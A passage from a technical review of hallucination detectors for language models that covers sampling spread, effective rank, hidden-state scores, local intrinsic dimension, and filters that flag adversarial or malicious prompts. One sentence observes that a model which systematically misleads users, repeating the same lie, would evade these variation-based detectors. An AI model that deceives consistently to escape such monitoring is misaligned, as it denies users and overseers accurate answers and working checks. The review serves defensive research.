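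If nine of ten answers share a meaning and the tenth differs, the discrete entropy is −(0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or 0.33. Its exponential, 1.38, can be read as an effective number of meanings. Across 30 combinations of models and datasets, semantic entropy averaged an AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for an entropy that treats every wording as a separate answer.

The clustering can also go wrong. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, Llama 2 answered "1998" in one sample and "1 October 1998" in others. The second model put these in separate clusters, and the method flagged a correct answer as a confabulation.

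### From clusters to effective rank

Wang and colleagues sample m₁ answers to the question, take the hidden state of each answer's last token at m₂ layers, stack the m₁ × m₂ vectors into a matrix and compute its effective rank from the singular values. Their main experiment uses ten answers and one middle layer. Unlike EigenScore, the method needs no added constant.

Effective rank and semantic entropy are closely related. Suppose every meaning had its own direction in the space of hidden states, perpendicular to the others, and the hidden states were equally long. With nine answers of one meaning and one of another, the squared singular values would be in the ratio 9 to 1, and an effective rank computed from them would be 1.38, which is exactly the exponential of the discrete semantic entropy. Wang's group uses the singular values themselves, in the ratio 3 to 1, which gives 1.75, so their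 version gives more weight to a single differing answer.

Using five middle layers instead of one did not consistently improve the average AUROC, which fell from 0.764 to 0.760 on Llama-2-7B, rose from 0.755 to 0.759 on Llama-2-13B and stayed at 0.777 on Mistral-7B. Using several layers also makes the rank harder to interpret. Even if all ten answers were identical, each would contribute five different vectors, one per layer, so the rank could exceed 1.

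### The 2025 comparison

Wang and colleagues compared the methods on Llama-2-7B-chat, Llama-2-13B-chat and Mistral-7B-v0.1, using questions from TriviaQA, SQuAD, BioASQ (biomedicine) and Natural Questions (queries typed into Google). They sampled ten answers to each question at temperature 1.0, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses tokens. They counted the model's answer as correct if its ROUGE-L score, which measures the longest sequence of words it shares with the reference answer, was at least 0.5.

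Effective rank had the highest AUROC in 8 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset. The averages over the four datasets were very close:

| Model | Effective rank | EigenScore | Semantic entropy | Discrete semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.7641 | 0.7623 | 0.7589 | 0.7588 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.7546 | 0.7517 | 0.7497 | 0.7474 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.7766 | 0.7710 | 0.7742 | 0.7747 |

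None of effective rank's leads is as large as 0.01, and other choices in the experiment made a bigger difference. Sampling 20 answers instead of 10 raised its average on Llama-2-7B from 0.764 to 0.783. For Mistral on SQuAD, its AUROC was 0.721 with 10 answers, 0.695 with 15 and 0.743 with 20, which looks more like noise than an effect of sample size. Semantic entropy moved in the same way, so these swings do not cancel effective rank's lead, but they make it look small. On SQuAD, both versions of semantic entropy outperformed effective rank for Llama-2-13B and Mistral.

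Temperature mattered more than any of this. On Mistral, the best average for effective rank was about 0.777 at temperatures of 0.5 and 1.0, but only 0.677 at 0.1 and 0.644 at 2.0. At very low temperatures, a model gives nearly the same answer whether or not it knows the fact, and at very high ones, its answers vary even when it knows the fact well. At both extremes, asking the model whether its answer was false worked better on average.

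Another reason for caution is that labels based on word overlap with a reference answer can be wrong. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) describes a model that is asked when *Pride and Prejudice* was written and replies in a full sentence that Jane Austen's novel was published in 1813. The reference answer is just "1813", so the overlap score is about 0.15 and the reply is labelled a hallucination. The wrong answer "23 episodes" scores 0.5 against the reference "24 episodes", which is enough to pass as correct under a threshold of 0.5. Wordy answers also leave more room for variation between samples, so wordiness can both raise a spread score and cause an answer to be labelled a hallucination.

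EigenScore beat semantic entropy on both models tested when the paper graded answers with ROUGE-L, but trailed it by 0.07 and 0.06 when a language model graded them instead. The paper did not test effective rank across sampled answers. Wang and colleagues defend ROUGE-L as reliable for short answers, but the reversal is several times larger than the leads in the table.

### Meanings or wordings?

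Wang and colleagues' own examples do not support very well their interpretation of effective rank as the effective number of distinct meanings. When asked for whom the temple of Vesta was built, Mistral sometimes answered "Vesta" and sometimes "the goddess vesta". These mean the same thing, but the effective rank was 1.71. For another question, Llama-2-13B named the same two thyroid hormones in every answer, sometimes including their abbreviations and once using a synonym, and the effective rank was 2.02.

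The effective rank can also be too low. When Mistral was asked who verbally attacked the broadcaster Steve Stone, its samples included five different answers, among them Joe Morgan, John Kruk and "his boss", but the effective rank was only 2.51. Llama-2-7B gave just three answers ("head", "brain" and "skull") when asked where the sphenoid bone is, yet the effective rank was higher, at 2.86.

Effective rank is better described as a graded measure of how much the last-token states of the sampled answers differ than as a count of their meanings. It depends on wording as well as meaning, because the hidden states for two wordings of one meaning point in somewhat different directions, while those for two different names may point in similar ones. Without centring, whatever all the answers have in common also adds to the largest singular value. Effective rank can still be useful for ranking questions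 by uncertainty, since answers that differ in meaning also differ in wording, but a value of 2 is not evidence that the model is uncertain between two answers.

### Is one answer enough?

Wang and colleagues tested whether a single answer from Llama-2-7B could be used to detect hallucinations, without sampling several. They computed the effective rank of the hidden states in every three consecutive layers and averaged the results. The average was about 1.9 for nearly every response, and its AUROC for detecting hallucinations was only about 0.57.

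They explain this failure by splitting the variance of a hidden state h into two parts, where θ stands for the model's weights:

Var(h) = E_θ[Var(h | θ)] + Var_θ(E[h | θ])

The first part, aleatoric uncertainty, comes from the random choice of tokens while the weights stay the same. The second, epistemic uncertainty, reflects gaps in the model's knowledge and is measured by how much the average hidden state would change under other weights that fit the training data about equally well. The argument is that every random token alters the next hidden state and the layers amplify the change, whereas training on a large dataset leaves little room for different weights. Aleatoric uncertainty therefore masks epistemic uncertainty in any single answer, and it takes several answers for missing knowledge to show up as disagreement.

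The paper calls this analysis heuristic, and it has a gap. Ten answers from one model all come from the same weights, so the differences between them belong entirely to the first part. Sampling more answers improves the measurement of that part but does not directly measure the second. A simpler reason to sample several answers is that one answer cannot show how much they vary.

A single answer can still contain a usable signal, despite the failed trial. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained supervised probes, which require labels, on one hidden state from one answer. For errors that varied between samples, the probes' AUROC was above 0.85 on every model and dataset tested.

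### When the model repeats a false answer

When asked whom a man named Frick removed from the police force, Mistral answered "the corrupt" in all ten samples. The correct answer was anyone he suspected of being a Republican. When asked what share of the world's population died in the Second World War, Mistral answered "3%" all ten times, which was correct. In both cases the matrix has only one singular value meaningfully different from zero, so its effective rank is 1.

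EigenScore also fails to distinguish repeated wrong answers from repeated correct ones. When asked which team has won the most Stanley Cups, LLaMA-7B answered the Detroit Red Wings ten times (the correct answer is the Montreal Canadiens), and the EigenScore was −2.63. The score was exactly the same when the model correctly answered "electors" ten times to a question about the Holy Roman Empire. Identical answers to the same question produce identical hidden states, so any measure of their spread gives the same value whether the repeated answer is right or wrong.

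Chen and colleagues tried to reduce the problem with feature clipping, which cuts off unusually large or small activations in the second-to-last layer during generation. This is meant to make overconfident answers vary more, but it can also make correct answers vary. Clipping raised the AUROC of EigenScore by about 0.01 on LLaMA-7B. The paper shows three repeated answers that did not match the reference. With clipping, EigenScore flagged two of them, both arguably correct. One named California as a top wine-producing state, and the other named Edward Kenway as the player's character in *Assassin's Creed 4*. It still missed the third, which wrongly named Freddie Mercury as the singer on "The Great Gig in the Sky".

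Tan and colleagues measured how often models repeat the same error across samples. They counted an error as self-consistent if 15 sampled answers all had the same meaning as the model's most likely answer. Across Qwen and Llama models of 1 to 72 billion parameters, errors that varied between samples became much rarer with size, while self-consistent errors stayed about as frequent or increased slightly. If this trend continues, methods based on variation will fail to detect a growing share of the remaining errors.

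The same paper tested semantic entropy on each kind of error separately. Its AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92 for varying errors but between 0.36 and 0.54 for self-consistent ones. Most of the scores for self-consistent errors were below chance because correct answers sometimes vary, while self-consistent errors by definition do not. The paper did not test EigenScore or effective rank, but both rely on the same differences between samples, so there is little reason to expect them to do better. Supervised probes also did worse on self-consistent errors, though they remained well above chance.

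Farquhar and colleagues designed their method to detect confabulations. They say it does not address models that are confidently wrong because training taught them a misconception or led them to mislead users systematically. A model that tells the same lie every time would score low on all of these measures of variation across sampled answers.

### The cost of sampling

Generating the answers takes almost all of the time. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, effective rank took an average of 9.5 seconds per question, practically the same as generating ten answers without any detection. Semantic entropy took 11.7 seconds because it uses a second model to compare meanings. Chen and colleagues report that computing EigenScore, including clipping, takes 0.06 seconds. They also note that generating ten answers takes less than ten times as long as generating one. In their experiments, accuracy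 improved up to about 15 answers and then levelled off.

*Hallucination Detox* (Mohammadzadeh, Guerra and colleagues, 2024) introduces an approximation of EigenScore that runs up to twice as fast. It is meant for repeated use during training. It speeds up only the calculation on the hidden states, so a user checking one answer would still have to wait for the model to generate the other nine.

Long texts take more computation to check. To check biographies written by GPT-4, Farquhar and colleagues split each one into separate claims, had a language model write questions that each claim would answer, and sampled three new answers to every question. Applying effective rank to whole passages would avoid these steps but probably not work, because two long texts rarely end in the same hidden state even if they agree on the facts. When Llama-2-13B listed the symptoms of a rare syndrome, nearly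 every list was worded differently, and the effective rank was already 7.8 out of a maximum of 10.

Effective rank and EigenScore also require access to the model's hidden states, which companies usually do not provide when they offer a model only as an online service. Discrete semantic entropy needs only the text of the answers. Where hidden states are available, the main practical advantage of effective rank is that it avoids the need for a second model and saves about two seconds per question.

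## The spread of token states within one forward pass

Instead of sampling ten answers, one can measure how far the token states of a single answer spread, which takes less compute. If the text already exists, this takes one forward pass. Feeding a fixed text through a network and recording its activations is called teacher forcing.

### Hidden score and matrix entropy

*LLM-Check* (Sriramanan, Bharti and colleagues, 2024) introduced the hidden score, the log-determinant score of the token states at one layer, for the prompt and response together. It uses the squared singular values of the activation matrix as the eigenvalues. The paper treats a higher score as a sign of hallucination. The method does not centre the states, and the paper reports that doing so made no noticeable difference. Because the matrix includes the prompt's tokens, the score for a short answer to a long prompt mostly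 reflects the prompt.

Researchers disagree about what the score means. Sriramanan's group reasons that because a model that hallucinates on one run often answers correctly on another, it should be sensitive to false content in a text, and that this sensitivity should affect how its hidden states relate to one another. Cheng, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models*, take the score to reflect the model's confidence in its own output. Yeats and colleagues describe it as a volume, with a larger volume indicating a more diffuse representation. The formula itself supports only the description as a volume.

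The original results were weak. On 334 passages, half of which contained errors that human annotators had marked, the hidden score had an AUROC of 0.58 with Llama-2-7B. EigenScore, with 20 extra answers per prompt, had 0.59. With so few passages, the standard error is about 0.03, and the 0.58 comes from the best of 32 layers. The AUROC also depended heavily on the type of error. It was 0.81 for invented content but 0.56 for subjective statements. However, the hidden score was much faster, taking 2.7 seconds per passage for all 32 layers, while EigenScore took 98 seconds, including the time to generate the extra answers.

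The same paper introduced the attention score, which reached 0.72 on these passages. Each token distributes a total attention weight of 1 over itself and the tokens before it, and the attention score is the average logarithm of the weight that tokens give to themselves. The score is a useful comparison because it comes from the same forward pass, although it does not measure dimension.

Matrix entropy is the Shannon entropy of the same eigenvalues, each divided by their sum, so it is the logarithm of an effective rank. Skean and colleagues applied this formula to the tokens within a prompt. Yeats and colleagues then tested it as a hallucination detector.

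### Following the spectrum as a model writes

*EigenTrack* (Ettori, Darabi and colleagues, 2025) computes the spectrum repeatedly during generation. It joins each token's hidden states from several layers into one long vector, then stacks the vectors from a window of recent tokens. Windows of 25 to 50 tokens gave the best compromise between accuracy and speed. Each window yields 22 features, including the largest eigenvalues, the gaps between eigenvalues, the entropy, and the distance from the Marchenko–Pastur distribution, which describes the eigenvalues of a large matrix of independent random numbers. A small recurrent network, which processes the features in order and carries information forward from earlier ones, then predicts whether the text is hallucinated. Computing the features requires no labels, but training the network does, so EigenTrack as a whole is not label-free.

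Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.94 across seven models. Ettori's group interprets the result as a drift towards noise, in which hallucinated text loses the few strong directions that stand out from the random baseline in factual text. Hallucinated text did have higher entropy and a spectrum closer to the baseline. But its largest eigenvalues also had a larger sum, which the paper describes as variance concentrating along a few directions. Entropy and the sum could both be higher if the activations were larger overall, because the sum depends on scale and entropy does not. In that case, the larger sum would not be evidence of concentration.

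A bigger problem with the labels is that a classifier could do well by recognizing that the question and the passage do not match, without detecting any falsehood. The researchers gave each model a passage with either a question about it or an unrelated question that another model had written, and they labelled the answers to the unrelated questions as hallucinated.

### One defect at a time

Yeats and colleagues designed their experiment to separate such properties. They wrote questions with numerical answers in three domains: multiplication, the years of historical events, and the number of times a word appears in a list. Every response followed a template. The correct response to "What is 4 x 3?" was "The answer to 'What is 4 x 3?' is 12."

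They then varied one property at a time. They made responses incorrect by adding a number to the answer or subtracting one from it, and underconfident by putting "maybe" or "probably" before the correct number. They made responses irrelevant by replacing the question in the prompt and keeping the old response, incoherent by repeating the response several times with different numbers, and incomplete by cutting it short. Most defects had several degrees of severity. They ran all the texts through Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct by teacher forcing and computed the scores at each of its 32 layers.

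The table gives the AUROC for the most severe version of each defect, at whichever layer it was highest.

| Defect and domain | Hidden score | Matrix entropy | Attention score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect, mathematics | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| Incorrect, history | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| Incorrect, counting | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| Incorrect, all domains | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Underconfident, all domains | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
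| Irrelevant, all domains | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| Incoherent, all domains | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| Incomplete, all domains | 0.83 | 0.39 | 0.83 |

The hidden score detected wrong products well, with an AUROC of 0.88 even for the smallest errors. For wrong counts, it was hardly better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.53 even at the best of 32 values. The best layer was 30 or 31 for mathematics but usually around 15 for history.

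When Yeats and colleagues pooled the three domains, the hidden score's AUROC for incorrect answers fell to 0.57, because scores differed more between domains than between correct and incorrect answers. Llama processes tokens from left to right, so a correct response and its incorrect version have identical hidden states up to the number that differs. Only the last few rows of the matrix change, whereas switching the topic from multiplication to history changes most of the rows.

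If the three domains are equally large, two thirds of the pairs in the pooled AUROC compare answers from different domains. When domain differences decide the order of these pairs, about half are ordered correctly by chance. The pooled AUROC is then a third of the average single-domain value plus a third, so even a score that worked perfectly within every domain would reach only 0.67. For the values in the table, this gives 0.57 for the hidden score, 0.56 for matrix entropy and 0.58 for the attention score, close to the observed 0.57, 0.56 and 0.60.

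### Why repetition separates the two scores

On incoherent text, the hidden score and matrix entropy gave opposite results. The hidden score's highest AUROC across layers was 0.03, so at every layer it almost always ranked incoherent responses below correct ones. Reversing its sign would make it an excellent detector of incoherence, but it would then miss incorrect answers, so a single threshold cannot catch both.

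The formulas suggest an explanation. Suppose a text has two tokens with hidden states (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0). Both eigenvalues are 1, so the hidden score is 0 and the matrix entropy is ln 2, or 0.69. Repeating the text adds two slightly different vectors, say (1, 0, 0.1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0.1). The eigenvalues are now about 2.005, 2.005, 0.005 and 0.005. The two small eigenvalues have large negative logarithms, which lower the hidden score to −2.3. They have almost no weight in the entropy and raise it only slightly, to 0.71.

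A near-copy of an earlier hidden state adds almost no volume but still counts as another token in the average, so the hidden score falls. Matrix entropy does not fall, because the copies leave the existing shares almost unchanged and their small differences add new directions. Even a small increase in matrix entropy gives a high AUROC if it is consistent.

Skean and colleagues found that a larger proportion of repeated tokens sharply lowered matrix entropy in the middle layers of Pythia-410M. This looks like the opposite of what Yeats and colleagues found, but they added sentences to a complete text, whereas increasing the proportion of repeats makes a text less varied. Skean's group also found that longer prompts have higher matrix entropy, which fits the result for incoherence.

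Length and repetition may also explain the results for incomplete and irrelevant responses. A correct response repeats the question from the prompt, so many of its tokens appear twice. Cutting the response short removes some of this repetition, which should raise the hidden score, and leaves fewer tokens, which should lower matrix entropy. In mathematics, the AUROC for incomplete responses was 0.99 for the hidden score and 0.00 for matrix entropy. Replacing the question in the prompt removes the repetition without shortening the text much, and both scores rose. Yeats and colleagues did not test this explanation. It requires only that the scores depend on repeated words and length, and dividing by the number of tokens does not fully remove the effect of length. The scores could therefore change even if the model did not detect anything wrong with the answer.

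### Comparing an answer with altered versions of itself

To reduce the differences between domains, Yeats and colleagues propose perturbation normalization. They find the number in the response, replace it with six nearby numbers (5, 2 and 1 below it, and 1, 2 and 5 above it), and compute the score for every version. If f is the original score, and μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the six altered scores, the normalized score is:

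f* = (f − μ) / s

For example, if the original hidden score is 5.00 and the altered versions' scores have a mean of 5.06 and a standard deviation of 0.03, then f* is −2. A correct answer should score lower than its neighbours, while an incorrect one should not. All seven versions share the same text before the number, so its contribution largely cancels out.

Normalization raised the AUROC of the hidden score from 0.56 to 0.96 for the smallest errors in all three domains combined. Matrix entropy also reached 0.96, and the attention score reached 0.89. The normalized hidden score did better on the mixed data than the raw score did on mathematics alone (0.88), so normalization seems to remove differences between questions within a domain as well as between domains.

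The method needs six more forward passes and a way to find the exact tokens that state the answer, for which Yeats and colleagues suggest using another language model. It also needs a suitable set of alternatives. These are easy to choose for integers, but it is less clear what the neighbours of a person's name or a medical explanation should be. A paragraph with ten claims would need a separate set for each.

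Normalization also changes what the score measures. If an answer is too high by one, the altered versions include the correct number, so the method effectively compares how well several candidates fit the text. The model's probabilities for the seven numbers would provide much the same information, and they come from the same forward passes. Testing the method against these probabilities would show whether the hidden states add anything. The method also can't help when the model itself gives a wrong number the highest probability.

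### Planted errors and a model's own errors

Llama did not write any of the responses in this experiment. Yeats and colleagues argue that this matters little because a model cannot detect that it did not produce the text. However, a model's own errors are usually words to which it assigned high probability, whereas a planted error may be one it would never have generated. Results for planted errors could therefore be too optimistic.

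Sriramanan's group found a difference of this kind for a score based on the entropy of Llama-2's next-token probabilities, but not for the hidden score. The entropy score had an AUROC of 0.77 on passages into which a language model had inserted errors, and 0.57 on passages with human-annotated errors. The hidden score had an AUROC of 0.51 on the inserted errors, no better than chance, so its success with planted errors in multiplication does not extend to planted errors in general.

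Cheng and colleagues tested the hidden score on model-written answers, with and without chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to write out reasoning steps before it answers. For wrong answers, these steps significantly shifted the distribution of hidden scores. In Llama models, they also brought the scores close together, which makes it harder to set a threshold. A threshold chosen for direct answers may therefore fail when the model writes out its reasoning first.

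The effect on AUROC is less clear. Chain-of-thought prompting lowered the hidden score's AUROC in only 53 of 96 comparisons. The paper concludes that methods based on several samples are more robust, but its counts give this little support. AUROC fell in 48 comparisons for EigenScore and in 56 for SelfCheckGPT-NLI, which looks for contradictions between sampled answers.

### What the spectrum adds to simpler measurements

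A spectral score can predict something about a model even if other measurements already provide the same information. *Before Attention Sinks Form* (Yang and Song, 2026) tested this on attention sinks. An attention sink is a token, usually the first, that receives a large share of the attention from later tokens even though it matters little for the current prediction. Yang and Song define a sink as forming at the first layer where at least half of the attention heads (the parallel units of the attention component) give the first token more than 30 percent of their attention on average.

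Sinks tend to form at characteristic layers, so a classifier could predict them from depth alone. The researchers therefore compared prompts only at the same layer of the same model. All prompts in the main experiment were 64 tokens long, which rules out length as an explanation. They centred the token states and summarized the spectrum with five numbers, including effective rank, entropy and the share of variance in the largest direction, together with the changes between layers. They then used logistic regression to predict whether a sink would form at the next layer.

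Adding the spectral features to measurements of current attention raised average precision, a ranking metric with a maximum of 1, from 0.857 to 0.913. When the researchers ranked prompts separately within each layer of each model, the gain was 0.107 for sinks that formed within two layers and 0.053 within three, with no gain within four. The size of the effect depended on the prompts. On 372 new prompts for Qwen3, the gain for sinks exactly two layers ahead was 0.10 (confidence interval −0.04 to 0.22).

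Yang and Song then added 18 simpler measurements of the activations, such as the largest values in different parts of a block and the relative length of the first token's hidden state. With these in the classifier, the spectral features added almost nothing. Other sets of 18 activation measurements, and random mixtures of them, had about the same effect, but 18 irrelevant variables did not. The spectrum appears to compactly summarize information that is spread across the activations and is also available in other forms. Researchers who report success with effective rank should therefore also test simple activation statistics.

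The spectrum can still affect what the network does. Yang and Song changed the singular values of the hidden states after one layer, keeping their mean and directions fixed, and this strengthened or weakened later sinks. Random spectral changes of the same size generally had smaller effects. In Qwen2.5 and GLM-Z1, moving the spectrum towards the pattern typical of prompts close to forming a sink weakened later sinks. The geometry's causal effect may therefore differ in direction from the correlation.

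### Confused and stubborn hallucinations

The detectors described so far in this section rest on the assumption that all hallucinations change the hidden states in the same direction. In *The Digital Dunning-Kruger Effect*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) distinguish confused hallucinations, which come with unstable internal reasoning, from stubborn ones, in which the hidden states converge too early as they pass through the layers. If this is right, a detector that measures only instability would miss stubborn hallucinations, much as sampling methods miss errors that a model repeats across samples.

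The GHOST method combines geometric features of the hidden states with the model's output probabilities in a non-linear classifier. It mainly targets confused hallucinations and uses early convergence as an additional signal. On four datasets covering finance, retrieved documents and general questions, it outperformed other methods that use internal activations. It was also competitive with methods that use only a model's outputs, with less than a tenth of the computation. Like EigenTrack, GHOST depends on a classifier, so its results do not show how well an unsupervised score would separate the two types.

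*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2026) gives reasons to doubt that hidden states reliably reveal stubborn errors. It finds that hallucinations with no basis in what the model learned form distinct clusters in the space of hidden states, but those that follow a misleading learned association largely overlap with correct answers. The paper concludes that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something it learned, true or false.

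*From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (2026) also finds that the model has similar confidence in stubborn errors and known facts. But the loss, the quantity that training minimizes, curved about 2.5 times as sharply around stubborn errors as around robust facts. Measuring this curvature requires knowing how the loss responds to small changes, which the spread of token states in a forward pass does not show.

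## Local dimension against a reference set: false answers and abnormal inputs

A researcher can estimate the local intrinsic dimension (LID) of a hidden state from its distances to other stored hidden states, which are needed because a single point has no spread. An LID detector uses a layer and a reference set, usually a hundred to a few thousand hidden states that the same network produced for other inputs. For each new input, it finds the k reference states nearest to the input's hidden state, computes the LID from those distances and flags the input if the LID is above a threshold.

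The result can depend on the contents and size of the reference set, and on the choice of layer, k and threshold. A set that holds only inputs somebody has checked gives a clear standard of comparison, but checking is a form of labelling. Including everything the model has produced avoids the need for labels, but a false answer may then have other false answers as neighbours. In a larger set, the k nearest points are closer, so the same k covers a smaller region. If a researcher picks the layer, k or the threshold by performance on labelled examples, the method is no longer label-free.

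### Altered images

Ma and colleagues used LID to detect adversarial examples, which are images altered to make a network misclassify them. The changes may be too small for a person to notice. They trained networks on three standard datasets (handwritten digits, house numbers and small photographs), altered correctly classified images with five known methods, and computed an LID for each image at every layer. The reference set was a batch of 100 images that they assumed to be normal.

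This detector needed labels. The researchers trained a logistic regression on the LIDs from all layers, using images labelled as altered or unaltered, and also chose k by its performance on labelled examples. For the alteration method they considered most effective, the AUROC was between 0.98 and 0.99 on the three datasets, compared with 0.91 to 0.95 for a detector that combined local density with the network's uncertainty. The simplest method was harder to detect in photographs, with an AUROC of 0.82. A classifier trained only on that method still scored between 0.82 and 0.93 on the other four.

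Ma's group presented the detector as a baseline and did not look for the hardest cases. It later proved unreliable on other kinds of altered input.

### Why the estimate should rise

Ma's group attributes the higher LID to where altered images lie. Normal images lie on surfaces with far fewer dimensions than there are pixels. An alteration can change every pixel, so it usually moves the image slightly off its surface. The altered image's neighbours then probably come from several surfaces, since the network would be unlikely to misclassify the image if nearly all of them came from the original one. Together, these neighbours span more directions than any one surface does.

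The estimate can also rise without any of this, only because the point is an outlier. In the earlier example, a point with neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4 had an LID of about 1.7. If the point moves one unit at right angles to the surface that contains its neighbours, the distances become 1.41, 2.24, 3.16 and 4.12, and the LID rises to 2.1. If it moves four units, the distances become 4.12, 4.47, 5.00 and 5.66, and the LID rises to 5.9. The neighbours have not moved, so their surface has the same dimension as before, but they are now all about equally far from the point, and the formula gives a higher LID when the distances are more nearly equal.

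Weerasinghe, Alpcan and colleagues (2021) prove a more general version of this in *Local Intrinsic Dimensionality Signals Adversarial Perturbations*. They derive lower and upper bounds on the LID of a normal point after it has been altered, using a second normal point as a reference. The bounds, particularly the lower one, increase with the distance the point moves. They are highest when it moves away from the reference point and lowest when it moves towards it.

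Ma and colleagues also added random noise to normal photographs, matching the size of the alterations. At the last layer, the LIDs of the noisy images were almost the same as those of the untouched ones, while those of the altered images were much higher, so the size of the change in pixels does not explain the rise by itself. The likely reason is that an alteration designed to change the network's output has to move the activations near the output a long way, whereas random noise mostly does not. This would also explain why the LID of photographs became informative only in the last few layers.

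### Unusual prompts

*CurvaLID* (Yung, Huang and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to adversarial prompts, which are designed to make a language model produce content it would normally refuse to produce. The researchers train a small, separate convolutional network to recognize which of several datasets of ordinary prompts a prompt comes from. This network's layer before the output gives one vector for the whole prompt, and they compute the LID of that vector. They do not use the language model's hidden states. They also tried computing the LID of individual tokens, but a token's neighbours were often common words that carry little meaning.

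The paper's estimator uses the average distance μ to the k neighbours and the distance w to the furthest one. The basic formula is μ/(w − μ). For distances of 1, 2, 3 and 4, it gives 2.5/1.5, or about 1.7, as does the usual method. The paper's version also multiplies this by k, so its values are not comparable with LIDs from other work.

A classifier trained on prompts labelled benign or adversarial combines this LID with a measure of how sharply the direction changes from one word's vector to the next. Yung and colleagues report that it detects about 99 percent of adversarial prompts and trains in 15 minutes on one GPU. However, the convolutional network has learned only to tell ordinary datasets apart, so a high LID shows that a prompt is unlike those datasets, and a harmless prompt of an unfamiliar type might also have one. The method is a filter on the text and gives no information about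 the internal state of the language model it protects.

Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues (2025), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models*, use the language model's hidden states without a reference set. At each layer, they estimate the intrinsic dimension of the set of points formed by the prompt's own tokens. A linear classifier trained on these estimates distinguished malicious from benign prompts with an accuracy of 90 to 95 percent, better than the safety classifiers Llama Guard and ShieldGemma on the same data. A classifier that used the entropy of the model's next-token predictions at each layer performed about as well. The two measures are related, because the intrinsic dimension was strongly correlated with how improbable the prompt's tokens were, on average, under the model.

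The same study shows that the effect of shuffling on dimension depends on which points count as neighbours. When Viswanathan and colleagues shuffled the tokens of 1,024-token texts, the intrinsic dimension of the tokens within each text rose. Earlier work had compared the last tokens of many different texts and found that shuffling lowers the dimension. Abnormal text therefore does not always have a higher dimension.

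### LID and false answers

Yin and colleagues used LID to detect hallucinations in 2024. They tested Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B on TriviaQA, CoQA, TydiQA (questions about a passage) and HotpotQA (questions that require combining facts). They drew each answer's neighbours from the model's answers to other questions in the same dataset. They did not separate true answers from false ones, so the reference set needed no labels.

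They chose the layer by adding up the LIDs of all the answers at each layer and taking the layer after the one with the highest total. This rule needs no labels either, but they based it on plots of labelled results, in which detection worked best one or two layers after the dimension peaked.

The study estimated local intrinsic dimension (LID) with Levina and Bickel's estimator and with GeoMLE, a corrected version that allows for uneven density. GeoMLE computes the LID for several neighbourhood sizes, fits a curve to the estimates as a function of radius, and extrapolates to a radius of zero. On artificial data with 20 dimensions, the correction changed the estimate from 15.5 to 20.3. It raised the average AUROC by only about 0.01.

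False answers had higher LIDs. Without worked examples in the prompt, GeoMLE had an average AUROC of 0.746 on the 7B model and 0.764 on the 13B model, compared with 0.694 and 0.736 for semantic entropy. The lead mostly disappeared with five worked examples. GeoMLE scored 0.791 and semantic entropy 0.781 on TriviaQA with the 7B model, while semantic entropy led 0.781 to 0.769 on HotpotQA with the 13B model.

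The 7B model answered only 26 percent of the HotpotQA questions correctly, so about three quarters of the answers in that reference set were wrong. The AUROC was still 0.71. The wrong answers cannot have been rare exceptions, although they may have been more scattered than the correct ones.

A threshold for LID does not carry over from one dataset to another. Estimated LID was 8.7 for true answers and 12.0 for false ones on TriviaQA, but 14.0 and 16.1 on CoQA, so a threshold between the two TriviaQA values would fall below both CoQA values. When Yin's group trained Llama-2-7B to follow instructions, the model's LIDs tended to increase while its accuracy improved, so a model with higher LIDs overall is not necessarily less truthful.

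The measure may also not have been very local. The AUROC rose with k and was highest when k approached the size of the reference set. At that point, the score describes how an answer's distances to all the other answers are distributed, and the assumption of a small, flat neighbourhood no longer holds.

Replacing the reference set with answers from another dataset usually lowered the AUROC, by at most 0.04, but raised it in three cases. Yin's group suggests that reference answers help more when they come from a dataset on which the model does well. Two of the three gains fit this explanation, but the largest does not. In that case, TydiQA answers worked better for TriviaQA questions than TriviaQA's own answers did, although the 13B model answered only 50 percent of TydiQA questions correctly, compared with 72 percent of TriviaQA questions.

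The researchers had predicted the direction of the effect by arguing that a hallucination mixes human text with the model's own. To test this, they gave the model the first half of a correct answer and let it write the rest. For the question of who played the title role in the Flint films, the LID at the last token was 4.8 for the correct answer, James Coburn, and 5.1 for the model's own answer, John Cusack. When the model had to continue from "James", it wrote "James Garner", which had an LID of 7.0. In all five published examples, the mixed answer had the highest LID of the three. But four of the mixed answers were also wrong, and several were odd strings such as "DR JOSEF SMEDA". The fifth, "ZIP PER1", was essentially right but garbled. The test therefore does not show whether mixing or oddness raised the LID.

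### A later test on newer models

Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) used Yin's method as a baseline in *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection*, and it performed close to chance. Across five question-answering datasets, its average AUROC was 0.53 on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 0.56 on Mistral-7B-Instruct. On TriviaQA it was 0.50 on both models, compared with about 0.77 in the original experiments without worked examples.

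The labels probably do not explain the difference. The new test labeled answers using exact matching and a language model as judge, whereas Yin's group relied mainly on word overlap. But Yin's group also tried labels from a model that checks whether one answer implies another, and the AUROC on TriviaQA was still 0.78.

Text after the answer explains only a little more. Llama often kept writing until it reached the length limit, repeating or contradicting itself, so its last token could be far from the answer. When Wang, Cao and colleagues used the last token of the first sentence instead, EigenScore rose from 0.55 to 0.78 on Llama, but LID rose only from 0.53 to 0.58.

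The choice of layer seems to be part of the problem. The layers that Yin's rule selected often performed much worse than the best layer. In several datasets, the intrinsic dimension of the newer models peaked near the output, so a rule based on the maximum will tend to select a very late layer. Unless a better rule restores the original results, there is little reason to rely on LID alone to detect false answers from these models.

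### Choosing a layer by its dimension

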